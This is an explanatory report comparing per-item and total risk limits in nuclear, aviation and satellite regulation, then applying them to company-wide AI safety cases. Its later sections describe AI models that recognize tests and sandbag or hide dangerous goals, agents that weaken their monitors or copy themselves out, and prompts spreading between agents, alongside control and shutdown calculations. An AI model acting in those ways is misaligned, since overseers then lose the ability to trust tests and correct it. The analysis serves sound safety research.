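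The UK government told Parliament that it would set up an independent panel to review the question. Reed Smith says in *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* that the panel was due to report by June 2026 and that the government will define "grossly disproportionate" in law. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late by the end of September.

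ONR's July draft of its revised principles, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps all the accident figures in the table but combines the first two targets. It also replaces the objective with a "regulatory focus level", below which inspectors "should not" seek further improvements, whereas the 2014 edition says only that they "need not". The operator's legal duty would continue below that level. ONR (2026) expects to publish the final version by the end of the year and to update the risk framework again once it has the panel's findings.

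### US goals for each reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a goal of no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor-year. Core damage means that the fuel overheats badly enough to break down or melt. The NRC's policy is that its safety goals are not limits.

A reactor that just meets the goal would have core damage about once in 10,000 years on average. A site with four such reactors would have core damage about once in 2,500 years, and a site with 12 about once in 830 years. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one case of core damage over 60 years rises from 0.6% with one reactor to 7% with 12, even though every reactor meets the goal. Each accident might release less radiation if the reactors are small, but a count of damaged cores does not reflect this.

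The NRC also has broader goals for public health, which compare the risk from a "plant" with the risks that people nearby already face. Fleming's *On The Issue of Integrated Risk* (2011) notes that "plant" could mean a single reactor or a site with several. In the titles of some safety reports, it means the whole site, but NRC staff have often applied it to each reactor. The staff considered this reasonable partly because no site had more than three reactors. That argument would be weaker for a site with 12 small reactors.

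EPRI, a research body for the power industry, finds a large margin between the public health goals and the core-damage figures that regulators use in practice. A site with several reactors, each at the core-damage goal, might therefore still meet the health goals even if they applied to the whole site. Checking this would require calculating the site's total risk, and the margin would shrink with each new reactor.

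### What happened at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had six reactors, three of which were running on March 11, 2011. An earthquake cut off the site's outside power, and a tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment. The three reactors that had been running melted down over the next few days.

The accidents also made each other worse. An explosion at Unit 1 damaged a cable that workers had laid to restore power to Unit 2. Another explosion, at Unit 3, damaged fire engines and hoses that workers were preparing to use at Unit 2. Hydrogen from Unit 3 flowed through connected pipes into the Unit 4 building, which also exploded. One emergency team had to deal with all of this at once, with few working fire engines, while radiation rose.

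Sharing equipment also helped. Workers used the one surviving generator at Unit 6 to power both Units 5 and 6, and neither reactor melted down.

A goal for each reactor, like a limit for each AI project, does not capture the risk that one event will cause several failures. Suppose three reactors each just meet the US goal of core damage no more than once in 10,000 years. If their failures were independent, all three would suffer core damage in the same year about once in a trillion years. If the only cause were a flood that reaches all three, this would happen once in 10,000 years.

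ONR wants each facility to have its own safety systems for the faults it is designed to withstand. Facilities can share equipment for severe accidents if the operator shows that sharing does not make an accident at any of them more likely or more harmful. Emergency plans must also cover accidents at several facilities at once. An AI company with a single team for shutting down faulty agents would likewise need a plan for simultaneous failures, because a fault in a shared model could require the team to stop many products at once.

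### Measuring the risk from several reactors

Analysts traditionally assessed one reactor at a time, but interest in accidents involving several reactors grew after Fukushima. The NRC has since studied a US site with two nearly identical reactors, their spent fuel pools (where used fuel cools under water) and a dry storage facility. *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) describes how the researchers estimated the chance of core damage at both reactors.

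They first looked for events that could affect both, such as earthquakes, high winds, certain fires and losses of outside power or cooling water. They then looked for shared equipment, identical parts, connected buildings and common procedures. For each chain of failures that could damage one reactor, they calculated:

frequency of damage to both = frequency for reactor 1 × M × (C + P − C × P)

M is the share of the triggering events that affect both reactors. C, the coupling factor, is the chance that the same cause also makes reactor 2 fail. P is the chance that reactor 2 suffers core damage anyway after such an event.

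Suppose a chain of failures damages reactor 1 once in a million years, half of the triggering events affect both reactors, and P is 0.1%. With a coupling factor of 0.2, both reactors suffer core damage about once in 10 million years. Without coupling, this would happen about once in 2 billion years, so coupling makes it 200 times more likely.

The researchers used 0.2 for most shared equipment failures. They used 1, meaning that both reactors always fail together, for some very large groups of identical parts, some operator actions and many earthquake failures. They chose high values because data on such failures are scarce, so the result is more likely to overstate the chance of a double accident than to understate it, provided that they found all the important connections.

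In a companion paper of the same name, Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that earthquakes accounted for more than half of the estimated frequency of core damage at both reactors. They then examined a scenario in which a large earthquake also makes the fuel pools leak. Staff would have about 10 hours to add water to the pools and, in some versions of the scenario, about 22 hours to start spraying water inside the reactors' containment buildings. Both tasks need the same portable pumps, water supplies and operators.

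The researchers calculated combinations of reactor and pool releases with a total frequency of about 3 in 100 million a year. In the worst combination, the pools caused 72% of the radiation dose to people within 50 miles, which an assessment of the reactors alone would have missed. But the risk from reactors and pools failing together was well below the risk from either failing alone.

This result is reassuring about simultaneous accidents but not about the site's total risk. When accidents rarely overlap, the total is close to the sum of the separate risks, so a second reactor nearly doubles the chance of core damage somewhere on the site. The study was also a proof of concept that covered only one combined scenario in detail. Its main results describe the plant as it was in 2012, before US operators added portable safety equipment.

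### Can anyone estimate such rare accidents?

It would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage to show from experience alone, at 95% confidence, that a type of reactor meets the US goal. Operators therefore have to combine data on pumps, valves and human errors with assumptions about how such failures could occur together. In an older report, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, called the resulting estimates overly optimistic because they left out spent fuel pools and the NRC had not set minimum standards for the calculations. The NRC's new study includes the spent fuel pools at one site, and its results suggest that leaving them out could matter a great deal.

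Regulators reply that they do not rely on the numbers alone. ONR treats its targets as approximate, takes a pessimistic view when a plant only just meets one, and requires operators of the most dangerous facilities to prepare for severe accidents in case the estimates are wrong. It also warns inspectors not to be drawn into arguments about refining a calculation to get just below a target, since this "does not make an unsafe situation safe".

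This caution makes the limits harder to manipulate but less precise. Suppose a site's estimated risk is 60% of its limit and a new reactor would add another 20%. If the true risks are twice the estimates, the existing site is already at 120% of its limit. An inspector can still see which faults contribute most and ask the operator to fix them, but the total alone is a poor basis for deciding whether the new reactor would put the site over its limit.

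### Old neighbors and site boundaries

A new plant can also put a site over its limit because of the risk from older facilities there. If the existing facilities give someone nearby a yearly chance of death of 9 in 100,000, a new reactor that adds 2 in 100,000 would push the total over the site limit of 10 in 100,000. On an empty site, the same reactor would use only a fifth of the limit.

ONR's flexible use of the targets reduces this problem. ONR also accepts that a looser standard may be more realistic for sites with older facilities, but only for radiation from normal operation, not for accidents. The site total is worth keeping because people nearby face the combined risk from all the plants. It also gives the operator a reason to improve or close old facilities if that is the cheapest way to make room under the limit for a new plant. This incentive works less well if the new plant belongs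 to another company, which cannot make decisions about the old facilities.

The total also depends on how site boundaries are drawn. If two companies run neighboring sites that each just meet the limit, someone who lives between them could face a yearly chance of death of 2 in 10,000. If one company ran both as a single site, their combined limit would be 1 in 10,000.

For normal operation, ONR treats everything under one operator's control as a single site, since that operator can plan radiation protection for all of it. Official guidance advises keeping the public's dose from each site below 0.3 mSv a year, so three neighboring sites would together stay below the legal limit of 1 mSv. ONR has no similar way to divide accident risk between neighbors. Its accident targets apply to each site separately, even when sites share systems or could affect each other, though the operators must then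 cooperate on safety cases and emergency plans. An AI company could exploit a similar gap by moving products into subsidiaries with their own ceilings, unless one ceiling covered the whole group.

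## Limits per aircraft system and per satellite

The US goal for reactors applies to each one separately, and regulators use similar limits for aircraft systems and satellites. For a large passenger aircraft, the limit on each type of catastrophic failure works like an allocated risk budget, because regulators derived it from a total for all the aircraft's systems. The US limit for a satellite that falls back to Earth is a per-project tolerance.

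### How regulators arrived at one in a billion

British regulators worked out the aircraft limit in the 1960s, while certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, includes a history of their reasoning:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours.
2. Problems with aircraft systems, such as controls or electrical power, caused roughly 10% of these accidents. In a new design, such problems should therefore cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours.
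3. An aircraft has at most 100 "catastrophic failure conditions", meaning failures that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.
4. An equal share of the total for each condition is one in a billion flight hours.

In symbols, 10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Regulators assumed "arbitrarily" that there were about 100 conditions. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older version of the European guidance, explains that they did so because nobody could say whether an aircraft met the total until someone had analyzed all its systems together. With a fixed share, the engineers who design the flight controls can check their own work without waiting for figures from every other team.

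The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and updated the underlying rule in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which the guidance defines as about 1 in a billion per flight hour or less. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same limit, according to a summary by the training company Sassofia (2024). The US limits are looser for less severe failures, at about 1 in 10 million per flight hour for a "hazardous" condition, which might kill a few people, and 1 in 100,000 for a "major" one, which might injure passengers.

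Because failure data are imprecise, the FAA may accept a calculated probability of up to three in a billion for a catastrophic condition. If all 100 conditions were at that level, the total would be three times the British regulators' starting figure.

The limit is also a rate, so the number of accidents it permits grows with the amount of flying. Suppose all the aircraft of one type fly 100 million hours before they retire. A single condition at the limit would occur 0.1 times on average, which fits the FAA's description of an extremely improbable event as one that nobody expects in the life of the whole fleet. But 100 such conditions would cause an average of ten accidents.

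### Aircraft with more than 100 failure conditions

If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour, its systems would cause about three severe accidents in 10 million flight hours instead of one. The FAA asks manufacturers to show that each condition is extremely improbable, that no single failure can cause it, and that they have dealt with hidden failures. None of these tests depends on the number of conditions, so the limit for each condition is the same whether an aircraft has 40 or 400.

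The FAA began assigning probabilities in 1982 so that the growing number of safety-critical systems would not make catastrophic accidents more likely. A fixed limit for each failure condition achieves this only if there are at most 100 conditions or if most have probabilities well below it.

The rules do prevent one kind of project splitting. The FAA defines a failure condition by its effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it, and the probability calculation must include every combination of failures that contributes to that condition. A manufacturer therefore cannot get a larger allowance by listing ten causes of the same loss of control as ten conditions. But a new function that can fail catastrophically in a new way adds another allowance of one in a billion.

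Regulators can also apply the same share to aircraft that the original calculation did not cover. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA planned to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas. If an air taxi had only 20 catastrophic conditions, its systems would cause at most one severe accident in 50 million flight hours, a stricter total than for an airliner. But if air taxis flew ten times as many hours as airliners, they could still have twice as many such accidents.

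Aviation's accident record can partly substitute for counting the conditions. Showing from experience alone, at 95% confidence, that a given failure meets its limit would take about 3 billion flight hours without that failure. Showing that the total meets its limit of 1 in 10 million would take only about 30 million hours without an accident caused by any system. A regulator could therefore notice that the total was too high even if nobody could measure the individual shares. The FAA says its probabilities are not accident-rate goals, but it has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

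### Aircraft failures that share a cause

The FAA deals with shared causes mainly by requiring that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Any group of failures counts as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

Suppose a flight control system has two computers, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight, and the aircraft crashes only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a crash is 1 in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. But if one in every 1,000 failures of the first computer comes from a fault that also disables the second, the chance rises to about 1 in 100 million, ten times the limit. The FAA would normally reject the design even if the shared fault were much rarer, because a single fault could cause a crash.

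Exceptions are narrow, such as a failure so physically implausible that any experienced engineer would rule it out. Manufacturers must also look for minor failures that could together be catastrophic, as might happen when a faulty sensor feeds wrong data to several systems.

The numerical limits do not cover every kind of error. The FAA considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of pilot errors. For complex systems, it relies on stricter checks during development to find design errors, including software errors, and these checks become more demanding as the possible consequences get worse.

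Under a similar rule, an AI company could not count two filters that use the same language model as separate protections unless it showed that they fail independently. Filters from different suppliers might not qualify either, since Kim and colleagues found that language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The rule would be useful because nobody would have to estimate how often the shared fault occurs, which is usually the hardest number to obtain.

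### One in 10,000 for each falling object

Satellites in low orbits normally end their lives by falling into the atmosphere, where most of their material burns up. In 2001 the US government adopted a guideline that each re-entering object should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a casualty on the ground. A casualty here means someone struck by a fragment with more than 15 joules of energy, about as much as a hailstone 1.7 inches across.

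At first the guideline mainly concerned large objects such as used rocket stages. It did not divide a yearly total among an expected number of re-entries. If an operator brings down 5,000 satellites that each comply with the guideline but are right at its limit of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of casualties is 5,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.5, and the chance of at least one is about 39%.

The yearly risk depends on how long the satellites last. If each of the 5,000 works for five years and the operator keeps replacing them, 1,000 fall each year, and the expected number of casualties is 0.1 a year for as long as the constellation operates. Satellites that lasted ten years would halve this figure, though each would pose the same risk when it fell.

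### The 2023 forecast

Congress asked the FAA to examine this problem, and the agency responded with *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023). The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, produced the report's forecast. It assumed that 12 large constellations that companies had proposed by March 2021, with 54,902 satellites in total, would all be fully operating by 2035. Under that assumption, about 9,800 satellites would fall each year at random points along their orbits.

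To estimate the debris, the analysts used an older NASA prediction for Iridium communications satellites. NASA had calculated that a 560-kilogram Iridium satellite would leave debris with a "casualty area" of about 6 square meters, which is the total area in which a person would be hit. The analysts scaled this by weight, so a 286-kilogram satellite from SpaceX's Starlink constellation would have a casualty area of about 3.1 square meters. They then multiplied it by a figure for the number of people under the satellite's orbit, assuming that everyone was outdoors:

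3.1 square meters × 0.000019 casualties per square meter = 0.00006 casualties per satellite

The risk from each satellite is below the limit of 0.0001 expected casualties. But one planned group of Starlink satellites would have 1,436 re-entries a year in this type of orbit, for a total of about 0.08 expected casualties a year. The table compares the totals for four operators with the limit for each satellite.

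| Operator | Re-entries a year | Expected casualties a year | Average per satellite (limit: 1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (three constellations) | 8,386 | 0.53 | 0.6 in 10,000 |
| OneWeb | 709 | 0.021 | 0.3 in 10,000 |
| Telesat (larger constellation) | 167 | 0.022 | 1.3 in 10,000 |
| Theia | 10 | 0.004 | 4.1 in 10,000 |

A regulator that checked only individual satellites would object to Theia's, which weigh 3,000 kilograms each, and approve SpaceX's Starlink satellites. Yet together the Starlink satellites would cause more than 100 times as much expected harm as Theia's, and they accounted for over 85% of the forecast risk.

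The forecast for all 12 constellations was about 28,000 hazardous fragments and 0.61 casualties (people injured or killed) a year. The FAA also describes this as a 61% yearly chance of a death, but some casualties would be injuries, and an expected 0.61 casualties corresponds to about a 46% chance of at least one if they are independent. With the risk shared among more than 8 billion people, any one person's risk would be less than 1 in 13 billion a year, so a limit on individual risk would not have revealed the problem.

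The forecast also included a 0.07% yearly chance that debris would bring down an aircraft. With an average of 120 people on board, that adds about 0.08 expected casualties a year. The casualty limit for a random re-entry omits this harm, because it covers only people on the ground.

### SpaceX's objection and the Saskatchewan fragment

SpaceX asked for a correction, as Wattles (2023) reported in *SpaceX fires back at FAA report*. The company said its satellites burn up completely and the analysts should not have based their estimate on Iridium satellites. AVweb's *SpaceX Denies Public at Risk from Starlink Debris* reports that the NASA study was 23 years old and that SpaceX said the Iridium satellites were not designed to burn up completely.

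The total depends heavily on this dispute. The nine constellations other than Starlink would together cause about 0.08 casualties a year. The FAA acknowledged that the increase in risk would be minimal if SpaceX was right, and recommended determining definitively whether any Starlink debris survives reentry.

In August 2024, someone found a 2.5-kilogram piece of aluminum on a farm in Saskatchewan, Canada. SpaceX traced it to the lid of a modem enclosure on a Starlink satellite, one of a group that a rocket failure had left in too low an orbit. An object that heavy has more than 15 joules of kinetic energy at any speed above 3.5 meters per second. According to Starlink, both NASA's and the European Space Agency's software had predicted that the part would burn up completely.

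SpaceX concluded that the software underestimates how well small parts survive while they remain attached to a larger structure. SpaceX normally makes its satellites tumble before re-entry so that they break apart at a higher altitude. Several satellites from the failed launch never made radio contact with the ground and did not tumble, so they broke up lower than predicted.

The company has since corrected its calculations and modified its design. It aims to keep any surviving fragment below 3 joules and has begun steering satellites so that debris falls in the open ocean. In 2025, it estimated the casualty risk at less than 1 in 100 million for each satellite of the version it was then launching. At that rate, the 8,386 re-entries forecast per year would cause fewer than 0.0001 casualties a year, compared with 0.53 in the FAA's report.

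The fragment disproved the claim that nothing survives, but it does not show that the FAA's forecast was right. Starlink describes it as the only known fragment to survive contrary to the software's predictions. A commentator told the Star-Telegram that about 500 Starlink satellites had burned up in one six-month period. At three hazardous fragments per satellite, as the analysts assumed, they would have produced 1,500 fragments, and more than 400 of those would have fallen on land if the satellites had come down at random. The scarcity of finds suggests that the analysts overestimated the debris, although people rarely find surviving fragments.

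The absence of injuries is much weaker evidence. SpaceX (2026) reported about 260 re-entries in the six months to May 2026 and said its satellites posed "no calculable risk to life on the ground". Even at the FAA's higher estimate, that many re-entries would cause an average of about 0.016 casualties, leaving a 98% chance of none.

The incident also revealed two shared causes of failure that a per-satellite limit does not address. An error in the burn-up software affects the estimate for every satellite of the same design, so thousands of approvals could be wrong at once. A satellite that loses contact with the ground may also be unable to tumble on command or steer toward the ocean, which would remove both protections. In its July 2026 report, SpaceX lists four satellites with disposal failures that it attributes to suspected hardware faults.

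### Who limits the total for a constellation

The US appears to have no numerical limit on the total casualty risk from a constellation. Under a 2019 update to the government's guideline, programs are to limit the cumulative risk, but the update gives no figure and is written for government missions. The Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, recommends that operators calculate the risk from their whole system every year, but does not specify a maximum acceptable risk.

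The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US commercial satellites, applies the limit of 1 in 10,000 to each satellite. In 2020 it asked for comments on limiting the total risk. Companies planning large constellations generally preferred that each satellite be assessed separately, while others supported a limit on the total. The FCC had not adopted a limit on the total by September 2023, and in 2025 Starlink still described the licensing standard as a limit for a single object.

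The FAA could write its own rule through its payload reviews, but said it would not if the FCC acted. If a company launched 50 satellites from the United States and a foreign company launched another 50 for it abroad, the FAA could consider only the first 50. When the FAA licenses several launches together, each must meet the same safety criteria regardless of how many there are, although its environmental review considers their combined effects. The FAA has also proposed restricting uncontrolled re-entries of rocket stages, which would reduce one source of risk without limiting the total.

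A yearly ceiling would be hard to divide among operators. Suppose regulators allowed 0.1 expected casualties a year. If they assigned the allowance in order of application, one operator with 1,000 re-entries, each at the current limit, would use all of it. If they divided it equally among 12 operators, each could bring down only 83 such satellites a year, whether it had a hundred in orbit or 30,000. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count a satellite in the year it launches or the year it falls, and the latter may be hard to predict. Risk can also be concentrated in a single year, even when the long-term average is low. When Iridium's operator neared bankruptcy, it proposed bringing down all 74 of its satellites in about a year.

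The FCC does require a running total for a different risk, that of dead satellites colliding with others. SpaceX must report the total number of years its failed second-generation satellites are likely to remain in orbit. In July 2026 the total was 0.81 years, from one satellite. A regulator can therefore track a cumulative measure for a whole constellation, at least when the operator has good data on every satellite.

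### When a limit per item protects the total

A limit for each item keeps total risk within bounds if the regulator knows how many items there are, checks that number as it changes, and has a rule for revising each item's share. Aircraft regulators had a limit on total risk and an assumed number of failure conditions, but their tests for catastrophic failures don't check that number or automatically change each condition's share. They can rely on the accident record to some extent because airliners fly so many hours. Satellite regulators can easily count Starlink re-entries because SpaceX lists each one, but they have no limit on total risk to compare the count with.

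The share is harder to revise once items are in use. Under a ceiling of 0.1 casualties a year, 1,000 yearly re-entries can each have a risk of 1 in 10,000. At 9,800 re-entries, the share falls to 1 in 98,000, but an operator cannot rebuild the satellites already in orbit, though it can steer some of them toward the ocean. To offset the remaining excess risk, the regulator must require later satellites to be even safer or approve fewer of them. It could avoid much of this by planning for 10,000 yearly re-entries from the start and setting the share at 1 in 100,000, but this would impose stricter requirements while there are still few satellites.

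An AI company could revise its shares more easily, because it can add a filter to a model that customers are already using. But it would be less certain how many items to count, because a model that runs in 1,000 products could count as one item or 1,000.

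## Safety cases for AI systems

British nuclear operators must write safety cases, which are structured arguments for safety. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have been adapting them to AI models. An organization with a safety case for each deployment could try to combine them into a single case for everything it runs, but it would have to add several things that the separate cases leave out.

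### How a safety case is built

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts, which they illustrate with an imaginary AI system open to the public:

- Scope: the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. Anyone with a free account can use the system, and an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to staff. The case allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, after which the developer must write a new one.
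- Objectives: what the developer must show. Here, the yearly chance that the system causes an event killing 1,000 or more people must be below 1 in 10 million.
- Arguments: the claims that together imply the objective. The system is not capable enough to cause such an event, because it stays below a set of capability limits.
- Evidence: test results, reports from outside testers, and expert advice on where to set the limits.

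Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Suppose a company's rules allow the release of any model that scores below 50% on a biology test. A score of 40% shows the company followed its rules, but in a safety case the company must also explain why a model that scores 49% could not help someone build a weapon.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, propose a method for large collections of AI systems, which they call macrosystems. The developer takes six steps:

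1. Describe the AI systems, other software and staff in the proposed deployment, and the setting.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes, such as a model copying itself to an outside server.
3. Justify assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the model.
4. Divide the collection into small subsystems, such as an agent and the filter that monitors it.
5. Show that each subsystem is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone.
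6. Show that the subsystems are unlikely to cause one together.

A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. For very advanced systems, the developer might have to rely on the judgment of other AI systems that have proved credible. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in that order as models improve. OpenAI can no longer argue that its latest models are unable to cause a catastrophe through cyberattacks, since it rates them Critical in cybersecurity.

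### What each case covers

| Source | What the case covers | Limit on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | All the AI systems in one proposed deployment | For example, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during the deployment |
| Buhl and colleagues | One system, open to the public | Below 1 in 10 million a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people |
| Anthropic's 2025 pilot | Claude Opus 4 and similar models | No number |

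The method supports one decision at a time, such as whether to give 1,000 testers access to a chatbot, so it covers products already in use only if the developer includes them in the macrosystem. In principle, a macrosystem could include everything a company runs.

Published safety cases are narrower. Anthropic (2025) wrote a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage that contributes to a later catastrophe. The report also covers Opus 4.1, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. It examines nine routes to harm, including poisoned training data for future models and sabotaged decisions inside governments. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but not completely negligible" and did not think it understood the routes well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability. Its 2026 risk reports cover the whole company but have no rule for combining their ratings.

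*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of AI safety cases, lists other examples from 2025, including a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, a sample safety case for safeguards against misuse, and a sketch for systems that depend on outside controls. Each deals with one danger or one kind of protection.

### Assembling a case for a whole company

A company might have three deployments of the same model, each with its own safety case, and a ceiling of 0.4% on the yearly chance of causing a catastrophe.

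| Deployment | Main argument | Estimated yearly chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | The model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon | 0.05% |
| Coding agent for businesses | Access limits and monitoring would stop serious harm | 0.1% |
| Internal research agent | The model has no dangerous goals | 0.1% |

The company first needs an inventory of its AI deployments, because a forgotten deployment has no safety case and its risk is left out of the total. The inventory should include test runs, since the 2026 break-ins happened during tests. The safety cases must also cover the same period and use the same definition of catastrophe. If the coding agent's 0.1% risk covered only a three-month trial, the yearly risk would be about 0.4%, enough to use up the whole ceiling.

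The company then needs a rule for combining the estimates. Adding them gives 0.25%, which cannot be too low if the individual figures are right and nothing is missing. Clymer and colleagues use a more exact formula:

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

P(A | not B) is the chance that A causes a catastrophe in a year when B does not. Suppose the research agent (A) would also cause a catastrophe in half the years when the coding agent (B) causes one. P(A | not B) is then about 0.05%, and the two agents' combined risk is 0.15% instead of 0.2%. The company should use the lower figure only if it has evidence of the overlap.

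Risks from interactions between systems need a separate entry in the company's total. For example, if the research agent helps write the software that monitors the coding agent, it could weaken the monitor, and neither agent's safety case would include this risk. If the company estimates the added risk at 0.05%, the total rises to 0.3%, which is still below the ceiling.

### What happens after a failed attempt

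Clymer and colleagues reject the simple formula 1 − (1 − p)^n for many subsystems, partly because a developer can react when it catches one of them attempting something catastrophic. In their example, the developer withdraws all its systems until it has a new approved safety case. A catastrophe then occurs only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one:

chance of a catastrophe = chance of any serious attempt × P(succeeds) ÷ [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

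Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 49% chance of being caught, and otherwise fails unnoticed. The chance that an attempt succeeds before any is caught is then 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. If there is a 5% chance each year that any system makes a serious attempt, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%. If the developer did not react to catching an attempt, a thousand independent attempts would almost certainly include a success.

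Under an organization-wide ceiling, a good shutdown rule can limit total risk even as the number of agents grows. But the rule works only if staff act on alerts, which OpenAI's staff did not do before the Hugging Face break-in.

A shutdown also comes too late if many systems act at once. If each attempt has the same 1% chance of success, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of 50 simultaneous, independent attempts will succeed. Clymer and colleagues describe other risks from having many agents, such as agents that pool their knowledge to design a weapon, or a malicious prompt that spreads from one agent to the next. An agent that fails without being caught may also learn about the controls, so Clymer and colleagues suggest giving models practice attempts before measuring how often they succeed.

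Testing thousands of agents together is difficult. Developers could instead measure how much the agents' research improves as the group grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and monitor the agents' messages for signs of coordination.

### One false assumption can defeat every case

The three safety cases in the example use different arguments, but all rely on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. If the model can recognize a test, it could fail the biology questions on purpose, obey the access limits while testers watch, and hide any dangerous goals.

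Suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests are misleading in this way. If three teams treated this as three independent doubts, they would calculate a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three cases are wrong. The chance is actually 1 in 20 because the cases share the assumption.

The estimate of 0.3% applies only if the tests are sound. If they are misleading and the true yearly chance of a catastrophe is 10%, the company's overall risk is:

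0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.79%

This is almost twice the ceiling, and most of it comes from the shared assumption. To stay below 0.4%, the company would have to be about 99% sure of its tests. More safety cases based on the same tests would not make the company any surer of them.

Anthropic's pilot report shows how this problem could arise. Anthropic uses three general claims to argue against most of the nine routes to sabotage: Opus 4 is unreliable at long, complex tasks, cannot reliably hide what it is doing, and is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic considered whether deliberate deception could have distorted the evidence for each claim and thought this highly unlikely, partly because the model was so unreliable. That reassurance weakens as models improve. During the outside review of the report, Anthropic saw warning signs in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which showed awareness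 of being tested.

An organization-wide safety case should list each shared assumption once, along with every deployment that depends on it. If new evidence undermines an assumption, the company can then reopen the safety cases for all those deployments together. It can also look for safeguards that don't depend on the assumption, such as a network block that works even if the model is deceptive.

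Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers also read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. One risk case aimed at a shared test could be more useful than three aimed at separate products. Even with a risk case, safety cases cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of. Critics in older industries have warned that safety cases can create false confidence. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

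### Should companies use risk thresholds?

An organization-wide case needs a stated level of acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues give five arguments for setting one in terms of likelihood and severity:

- It concerns harm to society directly, whereas a capability may turn out to be harmless.
- It lets a company compare different dangers in the same units, so it can spend its safety budget where it reduces the most harm.
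- It links risk estimates to decisions, which makes them harder to ignore.
- It makes it harder for a company to decide after seeing an estimate that the risk is acceptable.
- It leaves the choice of safeguards open, so better ones can replace outdated ones.

The main objection to risk thresholds is that the risk estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers. A threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different experts estimate each step of a biological attack, from idea to release, so that no one person controls the final figure.

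It is also hard to decide which of a general-purpose model's many effects a developer should be responsible for. People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch falls within this range, as would a limit 10,000 times stricter.

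To turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold, which is the preferred kind to rely on, a company models how AI could lead to the harm and finds the capability level at which the risk would become too high. A risk estimate can also inform a decision directly, for example by triggering a requirement to notify the company's board or a regulator, but it should not be the only basis for the decision.

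Preferring capability thresholds made more sense when the leading models were below most of them. OpenAI's latest models have already reached its top level for cybersecurity, so companies need risk estimates more than they did in 2024, although the estimates are still weak.

### How reliable the estimates are now

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each estimates yearly economic damage from four factors:

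expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The researchers first estimated the damage attackers would cause with little or no use of AI. They then estimated how each factor in that estimate would change if attackers used an AI model with a given score on two tests of hacking ability. A computer simulation drew many values from each factor's range to produce a range for the total damage.

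In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available at the time increased the expected damage. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied much more than their probabilities, and the spread widened for AI that could solve harder tasks. The researchers also asked language models to act as experts. The models produced similar probabilities but a lower total risk, with less uncertainty. A company that used models instead of experts to save time might therefore get risk estimates that look more reassuring and more precise.

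Uncertainty in several factors can make the estimate of total damage very uncertain. Suppose the best estimate is $100 million a year, and the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage per attack could each be three times higher or lower. If these errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the equivalent range for the total is about $15 million to $670 million. A company with a $300 million ceiling could not be confident that the damage was below that limit.

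Even so, the models can show where experts disagree and which safeguards might help most. But an AI that solves every task in both tests gets the highest possible estimate, so later improvements cannot raise it. More recent work has not settled on a standard method. *CENTRY*, from November 2026, also estimates expected harm, but it uses ratings of a system's components instead of attack scenarios.

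### Turning a tolerance into indicators and controls

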